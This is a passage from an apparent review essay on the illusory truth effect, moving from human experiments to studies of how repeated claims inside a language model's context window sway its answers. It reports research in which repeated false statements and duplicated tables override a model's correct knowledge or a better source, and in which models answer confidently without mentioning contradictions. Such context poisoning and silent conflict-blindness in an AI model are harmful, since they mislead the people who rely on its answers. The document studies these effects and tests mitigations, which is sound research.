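In Schmidt and Heck's third experiment, the fluency-first model's estimate of *F* was 0.08 for people told to expect a quarter of the statements to be true and 0.26 for people told to expect three quarters. The announced share shouldn't change how easily a repeated sentence reads, so *F* must include something besides fluency, perhaps a decision about how far to trust a familiar statement. A better fit for the fluency-first model is therefore not direct evidence that ease of reading overrides knowledge.

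### What survives of "knowledge does not protect"

Knowledge makes people much less likely to believe a falsehood. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, participants called repeated falsehoods true 31 per cent of the time when they knew the correct answer, compared with 41 per cent for new falsehoods when they did not. The title of the 2015 paper, "Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth", is therefore too strong if it is read as meaning that knowledge makes no difference.

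Whether knowledge also weakens the effect of repetition is less clear. In Schmidt and Heck's experiments, repetition raised belief in known and unknown falsehoods almost equally, which fits poorly with a model in which people rely on fluency only when they can't draw on knowledge. But a model in which fluency can override any amount of knowledge doesn't easily explain why, in the 2025 paper, repetition raised belief in implausible falsehoods less than in plausible ones. The answer may also depend partly on the participants. Schmidt and Heck cite work by Brashier and colleagues in which older adults relied more on what they knew and resisted repetition of known falsehoods.

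The knowledge-first model also allows for knowledge neglect. *K* measures how often people use their knowledge, so someone can know that the Pacific is the largest ocean, fail to think of it, and rely on familiarity instead. The dispute is over whether repetition itself makes people less likely to use what they know, and the present evidence doesn't settle it.

Both trees may also be too rigid, because they assume that a single source decides each answer. In the account by Fazio, Rand and Pennycook, knowledge and familiarity can both contribute to an answer, and repetition makes a statement feel slightly truer. This would explain why absurd claims gain almost nothing in true-or-false answers but move slightly on a hundred-point scale, and why the helpful cues made people more accurate without reducing the effect of repetition. Signal detection models work this way, with a continuous feeling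 of truth and a threshold for answering "true", but Schmidt and Heck discuss them only as an alternative and did not fit one to their data.

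## Why does repetition make a statement seem truer, and when is that a mistake?

The processing-tree models include a probability, *F*, that a person relies on fluency when judging a repeated statement. Schmidt and Heck caution that *F* could also reflect recognition, familiarity, or how well the parts of a statement fit together. Psychologists have built a rival explanation on each of these. The experiments suggest that ease of reading contributes to the effect, but it can't explain everything that reading a claim does, such as making people doubt statements that conflict with it. Whether trusting a repeated claim is a mistake depends mostly on where the repeats came from.

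### From easier reading to belief

Suppose one of the students from 1977 sees the claim about the capybara again after two weeks and doesn't remember it. According to the fluency account, her earlier reading makes the sentence easier to process. She notices the ease, doesn't know what caused it, and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) set out these steps and the evidence for them in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. They separately discuss a student who does remember the sentence, since she can reason that a claim she has heard before probably has some truth to it.

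There is good evidence that repetition makes processing easier. Reber and Unkelbach describe experiments in which people identified partly hidden words better if they had recently studied them. In other experiments, words slowly emerged from a covering pattern, and people recognised repeated words sooner than new ones. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish the ease of perceiving something from the ease of working out what it means. An exact repeat should help with both, and a paraphrase mainly with the meaning.

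People seem to notice ease mainly when it surprises them. Whittlesea and Williams, whose work Reber and Unkelbach review, showed people real words, pronounceable non-words such as HENSION, and awkward ones such as STOFWUS, then later asked which items they had seen before. People processed the real words fastest, but they were most likely to falsely recognise the pronounceable non-words. They expected to read real words easily, but were apparently surprised when a non-word was easy to read and took the ease as a sign that they had seen it before. This may also be why the illusory truth effect can disappear when every statement on the test list is a repeat.

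The last step, from finding a statement easy to process to judging it true, is the least obvious. Reber and Unkelbach favour the view that people learn this link because the statements they find easy to process have usually turned out to be true, though they also consider the possibility that it evolved.

### Easier reading without repetition

If people use ease as a sign of truth, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it seem truer, even the first time they see it. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this with colour in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance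 would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

The difference was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and later attempts to find it have had mixed results. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online experiments based on a 2008 finding that statements seem truer when they are unexpectedly easy to read after a run of harder ones. Participants read high-contrast statements faster than low-contrast ones but did not judge them truer, even when the change in contrast was unexpected. After combining their results with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

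This is a problem for the simplest version of the fluency account, since the contrast did make reading easier. One defence is that people can see why a pale green sentence is hard to read, so they don't take the difficulty as a sign that it's false, whereas they often can't tell why a repeated sentence feels easy. An earlier experiment by Stump and colleagues gives this defence some support. Participants who were given an irrelevant explanation for any change in their feelings during the session showed a smaller truth effect. But repetition may also work partly through something other than ease, which would explain why its effect is much more reliable than that of contrast.

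### Teaching people that ease means "false"

In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) tested whether the association between ease and truth is learned, by trying to teach people the opposite one. In a training phase, participants judged statements whose truth they could easily work out, such as "A day has 24 hours" and "Aluminum is heavier than gold". For some participants, all the true statements were easy to read and all the false ones were hard. For others, it was the reverse. Everyone then judged obscure statements shown in high or low contrast.

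Participants trained to associate ease with truth showed the usual preference for easy statements, while those who had learned that easy statements were false judged the hard ones true more often. In a further experiment, Unkelbach varied print contrast in training and repetition in the test. Participants who had learned to distrust clear print also distrusted repeated statements. This is some of the best evidence for the fluency account, because it suggests that people treated ease from clear print and ease from repetition as the same signal.

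Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition and fluency due to color contrast*, found limits to this transfer. Participants had more difficulty learning that ease meant falsehood when the training used repetition instead of contrast. When they learned this from contrast, they also didn't apply it to repetition. People may have had more practice treating familiar claims as true than treating clearly printed ones as true, which would make the habit harder to change. But if repetition and clear print produced exactly the same feeling, a lesson about one should apply to the other.

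The evidence for learning shows that ease does not always produce belief. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, concluded that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but people can change how they interpret that ease.

### A frown that relaxes

In *The face of illusory truth*, Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for a physical trace of fluency. They placed electrodes on the faces of 75 students, over three muscles including the corrugator, which draws the eyebrows together when people frown or concentrate. The students first sorted statements by topic. Ten minutes later, they judged new and repeated statements as true or false, and after a week they did so again with different statements.

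After ten minutes, the odds of a "true" answer were 2.52 times as high for repeated statements as for new ones. The students also answered repeated statements faster and frowned less at them. Less frowning was associated with more "true" answers, and the researchers' analysis suggested that it accounted for part of the effect of repetition.

That part appears to be tiny. When Stump and colleagues added the muscle readings to their statistical model, the estimated effect of repetition fell only from 0.924 to 0.899 in log odds. In the second session, a week later, students frowned equally at new and repeated statements, yet the odds of a "true" answer were still 1.38 times as high for the repeats. Students frowned about as much at repeated statements in both sessions, and the difference disappeared because they frowned less at new statements in the second. The muscle may therefore have responded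 more to the difficulty of unfamiliar text than to the ease of familiar text, as Stump and colleagues tentatively suggest.

A relaxed brow can mean less effort or a better mood. Stump and colleagues think that pleasant feelings are an essential part of the truth effect. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) found that repetition made positive and negative statements seem truer by about the same amount, which counts against that view. They called their conclusion preliminary because it rested on finding no difference. The facial study fits the fluency account, but its measurements explain too little of the effect to show that fluency is the main cause.

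### Recognition, coherence and belief by default

If repetition works through recognition, its effect should depend on whether people remember a statement and where they think they came across it, and it does. Brown and Nix found that when people had been told that statements were true, they later gave higher truth ratings to the ones they recognised. Arkes and colleagues found a smaller effect when people attributed a repeated statement to the experiment, a source that gave them little reason to believe it.

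But Reber and Unkelbach point out that repetition also raises belief in statements people don't recognise. In an experiment they describe, Begg and colleagues had a man and a woman read out statements and told listeners that everything one of them said was false. Listeners later judged even that speaker's statements true more often than new ones, though they would have rejected those statements if they had remembered who said them. Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis found the opposite on average for statements marked as false, perhaps because people in many of those studies did remember the marking.

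A vaguer sense of familiarity is harder to separate from fluency, because ease of processing can itself make something feel familiar, as it did with HENSION. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) review evidence that familiarity matters even without repetition, including a finding that people are more willing to endorse statements on familiar topics. But fluency could also explain that finding, since sentences on familiar topics may be easier to process.

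Unkelbach and Rom proposed a different explanation in 2017, the referential theory, based on how well the parts of a statement fit together in memory. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, illustrate it with the statement "The pan-American highway is the longest road in the world". A reader may already connect the highway with roads, but not with "longest" or "in the world". Reading the sentence creates those links. When she sees it again, its parts fit together better, so it is easier to process and seems truer. The theory therefore explains why repeated statements are easier to process, which the fluency account takes as given.

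The referential theory implies that repeating a statement should do little to make it seem truer to people who have almost nothing in memory for it to connect. Consistent with this, Ozubko and Fugelsang mention a study by Arkes and colleagues in which the effect did not appear for topics that participants said they knew little about. The theory also implies that reading a claim should make its opposite seem less true, because the opposite conflicts with the new links.

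Gilbert argued in 1991 that people believe any idea as soon as they understand it and need a further step to reject it. If he is right, the students in 1977 briefly believed each sentence as they read it and did not fully undo that belief. Distracting people before they can reject a falsehood should also make them more likely to keep believing it. Hasson and colleagues (2005) note that people under mental load do wrongly remember false statements as true, but argue that such results leave open whether people can also understand a claim and suspend judgment about it.

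Gilbert's account and the fluency account differ most clearly over what happens after a single exposure to a sentence. If Gilbert is right, the exposure has already changed what the person believes, and this could affect her other judgments even if she never sees the sentence again. Fluency from repetition has no effect until she sees the sentence, or something similar, a second time.

### Beliefs about other statements

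In *Illusory implications*, Mikell and Powell (2025) used this difference to test the accounts. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history. In each pair, a false premise implied that a second statement was true or that it was false. One premise was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986". If that were so, the second statement, "The space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003", would almost certainly be false, but it is true. Another premise was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which falsely implies that it continued during both world wars.

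Participants saw some of the premises in the exposure phase and later rated the truth of the implied statements. If exposure only makes related statements easier to process or more familiar, it should raise ratings for all of them. If people partly believe the premises, exposure should raise ratings for statements that follow from them and lower ratings for statements that conflict with them.

Ratings moved in both directions, as they would if people partly believed the premises. The table gives the effect of implication in each experiment, with 95 per cent intervals. The yes-or-no analysis reduced the ratings to "true" or "false", and its effects are in log odds.

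| Experiment | Task during exposure | Effect on ratings | Effect in yes-or-no analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | True-or-false quiz | 0.17 (0.02 to 0.34) | 0.28 (0.08 to 0.48) |
| Second (286 people) | Rating interest | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.56) | 0.30 (0.06 to 0.53) |
| Third (475 people) | Choosing the more believable of two statements | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

For yes-or-no answers in the second experiment, reading a premise multiplied the estimated odds of a "true" answer by about 1.35 when the statement followed from it and divided them by the same amount when the two conflicted. In the analyses of ratings, the general boost from exposure that fluency would produce was small and uncertain in all three experiments.

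The first experiment is weaker evidence because participants had already judged the premises, mostly as true, and may have wanted their later answers to be consistent. Mikell and Powell removed this pressure in the second experiment by asking only how interesting the premises were. In the third, they repeatedly reminded participants that the statements might be false and checked that participants understood this. The effect was smaller there, and the yes-or-no analysis was compatible with no effect. The second experiment therefore provides most of the support.

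Earlier studies had found that reading a statement lowered belief in its direct opposite. One of them, by Unkelbach and Rom with 89 participants, also measured response times. People responded faster to contradictions of earlier statements than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions less true. If speed reflects ease of processing, then ease can't explain the lower ratings. Mikell and Powell point out that these participants, unlike those in their own experiments, were not warned that the statements might be false, so they may have had a reason to believe them.

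Mikell and Powell conclude that merely considering a claim can produce some belief in it, much as Gilbert proposed. The results also fit the referential theory, since new links in memory could affect related judgments too. Or people may have remembered the premise but forgotten the warning, then used the premise like any other half-remembered fact. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that exposure changes more than ease of processing. Mikell and Powell still accept that ease of processing plays a large part in the ordinary illusory truth effect.

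### When a repeat is evidence

None of this shows that people are wrong to be influenced by repetition. Hearing a claim again is sometimes a good reason to believe it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the standard. If *T* means that a claim is true and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two reports of it, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid R_1, R_2)}{P(\neg T \mid R_1, R_2)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)} \times \frac{P(R_1 \mid T)}{P(R_1 \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(R_2 \mid R_1, T)}{P(R_2 \mid R_1, \neg T)}$$

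The left side is the odds that the claim is true after both reports. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and each of the others measures how much more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false at the start, and a source is four times as likely to report it if it is true. After one report, the odds that the claim is true are 4:1, a probability of 80 per cent. If a second, equally reliable source investigates independently and reports the same thing, the odds rise to 16:1, or about 94 per cent. But replaying the first report leaves the odds at 4:1, however many times it is replayed, because the replay would match the report whether or not the claim was true.

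Many repeated reports are only partly independent. Suppose each source reports the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, but half the time the second source copies the first. Once the first has reported the claim, the second will report it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false, so the second report raises the odds only from 4:1 to 6:1. A repeat from the same source can also be evidence if the source checked the claim in the meantime. If checking would have led it to withdraw half of its false claims and none of its true ones, hearing the claim again doubles the odds from 4:1 to 8:1.

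The note about the 100-row limit is a replay. Nothing happens between reloads that would remove the note if it were false, so a reload provides no new evidence. If the failed call made the limit 80 per cent likely, the limit is still 80 per cent likely in window 200. This is true for any reader, whether or not a language model has something like fluency.

The standard is harder to apply to someone who hears a claim from a good source and then forgets hearing it. She can reasonably rely on the claim's familiarity in place of the forgotten report. But if the report has already raised her confidence, she makes a mistake by counting the familiarity as additional support.

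### Is it reasonable to trust fluency?

Reber and Unkelbach defend relying on fluency by arguing that most of what people hear is true. Speakers usually try to tell the truth, and listeners are entitled to assume that they do. A fact also has only one correct version but many possible false ones. People should therefore hear the correct height of the Great Pyramid, for example, more often than any particular wrong figure. Reber and Unkelbach argue that relying on fluency looks like an error in laboratory studies because the experimenters deliberately remove the usual connection between repetition and truth.

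They make the argument precise with a simple calculation. If *p* is the proportion of familiar statements that are true, and *j* is the proportion that a person judges true, then her chance of being right about a familiar statement is

$$P(\text{accurate}) = pj + (1-p)(1-j)$$

In an experiment by Unkelbach and Stahl, 71 students judged about 59 per cent of repeated statements true. If 90 per cent of the familiar statements in everyday life are true, and a person has a 0.6 chance of judging any one of them true, the chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, which is better than guessing. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces enough true beliefs. Reber and Unkelbach conclude that judging truth by fluency, the ease with which a statement is processed, meets this standard as long as more than half of the familiar statements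 are true.

But the calculation assumes that true and false statements become equally fluent when people hear them, so fluency can't help a person tell which of the statements she has heard are true. Her gain over guessing comes entirely from the high proportion of true statements among them, and she would be right 90 per cent of the time if she believed every one. Reber and Unkelbach also assume that fluency doesn't increase with the number of exposures. Their argument may justify trusting a familiar claim more than a claim nobody has made, but not trusting a claim more after nine exposures than after one, as Hassan and Barber's participants did.

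A reviewer of the article raised a different objection, which concerns all possible statements, not just those a person has heard. Suppose that one in a thousand possible statements is true, and that a third of true statements are fluent, compared with one in a thousand false ones. A fluent statement then has only about a 25 per cent chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that the relevant statements are those people encounter. The reviewer's example also shows that a cue can be good evidence for a claim without making the claim likely. Fluency raises the probability of truth from 0.1 per cent to 25 per cent, but a person who believed every fluent statement would still usually be wrong.

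In practice, people don't keep track of why a statement feels familiar. In *Inferring the popularity of an opinion from its familiarity* (2007), Weaver and colleagues reported six experiments on how people estimate the opinions of a group. When one member repeated an opinion, people inferred that more of the group shared it, even when they knew the same person was speaking each time. The experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, not how true it seemed, but popularity is one of the things that would make repetition good evidence. In the earlier calculation, someone who mistakes one repeated voice for several will move from 4:1 towards 16:1 when the odds should stay at 4:1.

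Reber and Unkelbach's defence therefore works best where repeats usually come from different people who know something about the matter. It is much weaker for advertising or propaganda, where one source can repeat a claim as often as it can afford to. Unkelbach's training experiment showed that people can learn to interpret ease differently in such settings, but his participants could see during training which statements were false.

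An agent's notes file usually has a single author and may provide no such feedback. If most of the notes are accurate, the agent has good reason to give each one some credence on first reading, but no reason to give it more credence when rereading it.

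## Does repetition inside the context window raise a language model's confidence in a claim?

Repetition inside the context window raises many language models' confidence in a claim, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on how the experimenter measures confidence. When two texts in the window disagree, adding a second copy of one makes a model much more likely to base its answer on that text. In another experiment, repetition raised two models' truth ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale and barely changed the ratings of two others. None of these studies asked a model to report how sure it was of an answer, so there is little evidence about stated confidence.

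All the experiments put every copy of the claim in one context window, so they test something like an agent restating its note, not reloading it in a new window.

### A human experiment run on GPT-3

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) ran the standard experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. Each simulated participant was a separate run of text-davinci-003, an obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The result is mainly of historical interest, but later researchers built on the design.

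The team first had to decide what would count as an exposure phase for a model. They rejected using two separate prompts because nothing would carry over from one to the next. They also considered training the model further on the statements, but thought that would be more like learning facts at school. Instead, they had the model rate a list of statements, then wrote a second prompt that began with a record of those ratings and asked for new ratings. For example, the record might show that the model had found "Most frogs are green" quite uninteresting.

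Each participant, human or simulated, rated 32 statements and then another 32, half of them repeats from the first set. The statements came from a pool of 100, including "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Death Metal is very popular in Finland". Participants rated each statement from 1 to 6 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment (how cheerful it was).

The ratings other than truth help to separate an illusory truth effect from a mere exposure effect. If repetition raises ratings in general, repeated statements should be rated as more important, interesting and cheerful as well as truer. If only the truth ratings rise, the effect is specific to truth.

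Griffin and colleagues described the change with a straight line. If *r* is a statement's average rating when new and *r′* its average after exposure, then

$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the change for a statement rated 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt lets the effect of repetition vary with a statement's starting rating.

Both people and the model gave a statement a higher truth rating if they had earlier rated it for something other than truth. The increase was 0.26 for people (95 per cent interval 0.12 to 0.39) and 0.54 for the model (0.22 to 0.95). The other three kinds of rating did not change significantly for either. The model's interval includes the human figure, so the experiment doesn't show that the model was more susceptible than people.

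Both slopes were negative, so repetition raised ratings more for statements that had initially seemed false. For the model, the line predicts a rise of 0.81 points for a statement initially rated 2 and 0.27 points for one rated 5. But this model was often wrong about which statements were false. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the highest possible, while people gave it 2.0. A model that judged the facts more accurately might respond differently to repetition.

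The effect disappeared when participants rated truth in both phases, with an offset of −0.07 for people and 0.00 for the model. This is consistent with the finding that judging truth at exposure suppresses the effect in people. A simpler explanation for the model's result may be that its earlier truth rating was in the prompt, so it could repeat the same number.

### Four newer models in a simulated news feed

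Bouleimen and colleagues tested four newer models on the same 100 statements. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and 15 others appeared once each. The model could comment on a post, reshare it or do nothing. Then, in the same context window, it rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale.

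The researchers ran this procedure for every statement with ten different sets of surrounding posts, three times each, and for truth, importance, interest and sentiment separately. They also ran three of the models at two temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. This produced 336,000 ratings. The table gives the average truth ratings and the change in each kind of rating with repetition:

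| Model | Truth, new | Truth, repeated | Change in truth | Change in importance | Change in interest | Change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 3.82 | 4.79 | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.40 | 4.41 | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.60 | 4.70 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3.05 | 3.01 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

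The changes in truth and importance for GPT-5-nano were not statistically significant. All the others were.

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings. They attribute Qwen's pattern to mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama showed a small truth effect while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano showed no truth effect.

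The distinction between Gemma and Qwen is less certain than these labels suggest. Gemma's sentiment and importance ratings also rose by more than half a point, so much of the rise in its truth ratings could be mere exposure too. Comparing the changes also assumes that a point on the truth scale equals a point on the cheerfulness scale, and there is no obvious reason it should. Still, both models' truth ratings were about one point higher for repeated statements, and that rise matters to someone relying on those ratings, whatever its cause.

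The null result for GPT-5-nano is fairly precise, so any increase under these conditions must be very small. A separate analysis of each statement's average rating estimated a change of −0.06 at the midpoint of the scale, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.02. Llama's effect is less certain. The three runs of each set-up gave practically identical ratings, even at the higher temperature, and the main analysis did not account for this, which makes small effects look more certain than they should. In the analysis of statement averages, Llama's truth ratings still rose by about a quarter of a point at the midpoint.

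As with GPT-3, repetition raised ratings more for statements that Gemma, Qwen and Llama had initially rated lower. The fitted line for Gemma at the higher temperature predicts that a statement rated 2 for truth when new will be rated about 3.6 after five exposures, while the rating of a statement that starts at 6 will barely change. Some of this difference could be because high ratings have less room to rise, or because unusually low averages tend to be followed by higher ones. Still, the results don't suggest that a model's doubts about a claim will protect it from the effect of repetition.

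Ten of the 100 statements were opinions, such as "Money can buy happiness". Repetition raised Qwen's truth ratings of these by 0.50, lowered Llama's by 0.25 and did not significantly change Gemma's. With so few statements, it's hard to say whether models treat opinions differently.

Differences between statements accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in ratings, and differences between the feeds of posts surrounding them accounted for 25 per cent. An agent could therefore rate the same note differently in two context windows because of the other text in them, even if the note appeared once in each.

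The experiment also compared only five exposures with none, so it doesn't show how much each exposure contributed. The first might have produced the whole rise, or each of the five might have added to it. The comparison therefore can't show whether three restatements add anything to the original copy, which is the important question for an agent that has already loaded its note.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of repeated copies from the effect of the model's own actions. The model's replies stayed in the context window, and in a sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues printed, the model reshared the repeated statement before rating it 5. It may have rated the statement highly partly because a high rating was consistent with having reshared it.

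### From one copy to ten

Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, asked four models 1,000 trivia questions and kept the ones that each model answered correctly. They then put one, two, five or ten copies of a false statement in front of each remaining question. For example, the prompt might assert that Alfred Hitchcock directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* and then ask who directed it.

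The models are old, but the results show roughly how the effect changes with more repetition. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each model still answered correctly. Some scores without a false statement are below 100 because the models sometimes gave different answers when asked again.

| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
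| 0 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 82.9 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 78.1 | 51.6 | 35.9 |
| 2 | 75.9 | 64.2 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 28.7 | 18.2 |
| 10 | 68.7 | 57.8 | 26.5 | 15.8 |

For three of the models, the first copy caused the largest drop. For GPT-4o, the second copy caused a larger drop than the first, 16 percentage points compared with 7. In every model, the eight copies after the second had a smaller combined effect than the second alone. Hassan and Barber found a similar levelling off in people, though they measured truth ratings a week after the exposures. If an agent behaved like these models, its first restatement of a note would matter more than the next several.

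GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resisted repeated false information better than the two smaller models in this study. But after ten copies of the false information, GPT-4o still got nearly a third of the questions wrong, all of which it had previously answered correctly. Bouleimen and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 resist repeated false information.

Some of the errors probably had little to do with belief. An irrelevant statement before the question also lowered accuracy, to 95.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 86.6 per cent for Mistral, so extra text alone was distracting. The models may also have assumed the user wanted them to accept the false statement. When Fastowski and Kasneci used a prompt that emphasised giving the true answer, accuracy with ten copies of the false statement rose from 68.7 to 81.0 per cent for GPT-4o, but only from 26.5 to 30.1 per cent for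 Mistral. This suggests that GPT-4o, at least, got some answers wrong because of how it understood the task.

Accuracy shows which answer a model gives, but not how firmly it gives it. Fastowski and Kasneci measured that in three ways, one of which was the average probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer:

$$TP = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each $y_t$ is one of those tokens. The other two measures, entropy and perplexity, rise when the model is less certain about the next token.

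Fastowski and Kasneci report that a false statement in the prompt could raise a model's uncertainty about its wrong answers by up to 56.6 per cent. As they added copies of it, however, all four models became less uncertain about their wrong answers, in one case to 52.8 per cent below the level for prompts with no false statement. Uncertainty about correct answers levelled off.

These averages cover different questions, so they don't establish that repetition makes the models more confident in a falsehood. GPT-4o gave wrong answers to about 8 per cent of the questions with one copy and about 31 per cent with ten. A cleaner test would track the probability of a given answer to the same question as the number of copies increased.

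### Two copies against a better source

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured the probability that 13 open-weight models assigned to fixed answers. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families and ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, place, organisation or other entity, and the tables differed in only one detail. For example, one might give Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987 and the other as 15 October 1986. The prompt then asked for her date of birth and offered the two dates as options A and B. Because the entities were invented, the models could not have learned the answer in training. A model is also unlikely to know the batch limit in the agent's API note, because it applies to a particular company's system.

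The researchers read the probabilities of "A" and "B" before the model produced any text. They did this once without naming any sources and again after attributing each table to a source. The source preference for a pair of tables is the change in the probability of A:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.62 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user. Its preference for the registry is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes any preference for one date over the other. The researchers also presented the tables in both orders, because many models favour either the first or the second option.

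Across 7,440 pairs of tables, the models usually favoured government sources, then newspapers, then individuals. Eleven of the 13 models ranked government sources and newspapers above named people and social media users. Schuster and colleagues then tested whether extra support for a social media user's answer could overcome this preference for government sources.

Three conditions added support for a user's detail that conflicted with a single government table. In the two-table majority, two users each had their own copy of the same table. In the one-table majority, the same two users were named together in the heading of a single table. In the repetition condition, one user's table appeared twice under the same name. The gap is the change in source preference from the baseline, in which one user's table conflicted with one government table.

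| Condition | Users supporting the answer | Copies of their table | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One-table majority | 2 | 1 | 6.17 |
| Repetition | 1 | 2 | 30.04 |

How many times a table appeared mattered far more than how many users supplied it. The two-table majority adds both a user and a copy, so its result alone could mean that the models reasonably gave more weight to two users than to one. The one-table majority adds a user without adding a copy. In that condition, the gap was only 6 points and the models kept favouring the government. When one user's table appeared twice, the gap was 30 points and every model favoured the user.

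This is nearly the opposite of what the earlier Bayes' theorem calculation would justify. The models treated a replay almost like a second report, and gave little weight to a second reporter when there was no replay.

The one-table majority may have had a small effect for other reasons. Two usernames in a heading are easy to overlook, whereas a repeated table adds about a dozen lines. The models might count sources better if each user had a separate, differently worded sentence. The repeated text was also much longer than an agent's typical restatement, so the 30-point gap may be a poor guide to the effect of one extra sentence.

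A repeated table with no source mostly beat a single table with a named source, but repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source. So a repeated, unsourced claim in an agent's context window might outweigh official documentation that appears only once, though the documentation's named source would reduce that advantage.

The forced choice between two options may exaggerate how firmly the models held their answers. In another experiment, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", which is a sensible reply when two unattributed tables conflict. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 per cent. Others gave it a higher probability, including the largest Llama at 44 per cent and the 32-billion-weight Qwen at 59 per cent. The experiment didn't repeat any tables, so it couldn't show whether repetition makes a model less likely to choose this option.

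### Contradictions in long documents

An agent's context window usually contains much more than two tables and a question. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) put three incompatible answers to the same question inside a long document. They varied where the answers appeared, how often they were repeated, how the document was laid out, and whether the surrounding text was on a related subject.

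The models almost always gave one answer confidently and did not indicate that the document contradicted itself. Kurfalı and Östling also found a strong and consistent bias towards repeated answers. This suggests that the effect of repetition extends beyond short prompts with adjacent copies.

In the slides for a later talk, Kurfalı (2026) calls a model's failure to mention a contradiction "conflict blindness". The model gives an answer that part of the context supports and leaves out the part that contradicts it, whereas in hallucination nothing in the context supports the answer. Researchers can miss the problem if they ask a model directly to look for contradictions, because this warns it that there may be some.

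*Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on documents of about 1,000 and 25,000 words that contained two conflicting answers to a question. With the short documents, the models almost always gave one answer without mentioning the other. With the long ones, some models more often gave neither answer. The prompt had told the models to reply with only a name. When that instruction was removed, they mentioned more of the conflicts but still missed a large majority.

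A reply that leaves out a conflict can look very confident even if it includes no statement of confidence. Suppose an agent's context window contains three copies of its claim that the API rejects batches over 100 rows, and one page of documentation that gives the limit as 500. If the agent replies "100", a developer would need the answer probabilities to tell whether the model gave the two figures nearly equal probabilities or strongly favoured one.

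### Telling or training a model to ignore repeats

Schuster and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the effect of repetition. In the simpler one, they added instructions to the prompt to identify the sources for each answer and assess their credibility, along with a warning that "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice."

The instructions usually reduced the effect of a repeated table more than the effect of a genuine two-table majority, as they should. But in most models, repetition still changed which source ranked higher. The exception was the largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights, which kept its original ranking of sources. A shorter instruction that mentioned credibility but not repetition had a similar, slightly weaker effect.

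The other method was to train a model to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Schuster and colleagues made a copy of Gemma-3-4B and trained a small set of added weights in it, leaving the original as a reference. The training minimised the quantity

$$L = 0.2\,D\big(p_{\text{old}}(U)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(U)\big) + 0.8\,D\big(p_{\text{old}}(U)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(R)\big)$$

*U* is a prompt without repetition, and *R* is the same prompt with one of its tables repeated. The terms $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the answer probabilities from the original model and the trained model, respectively. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match.

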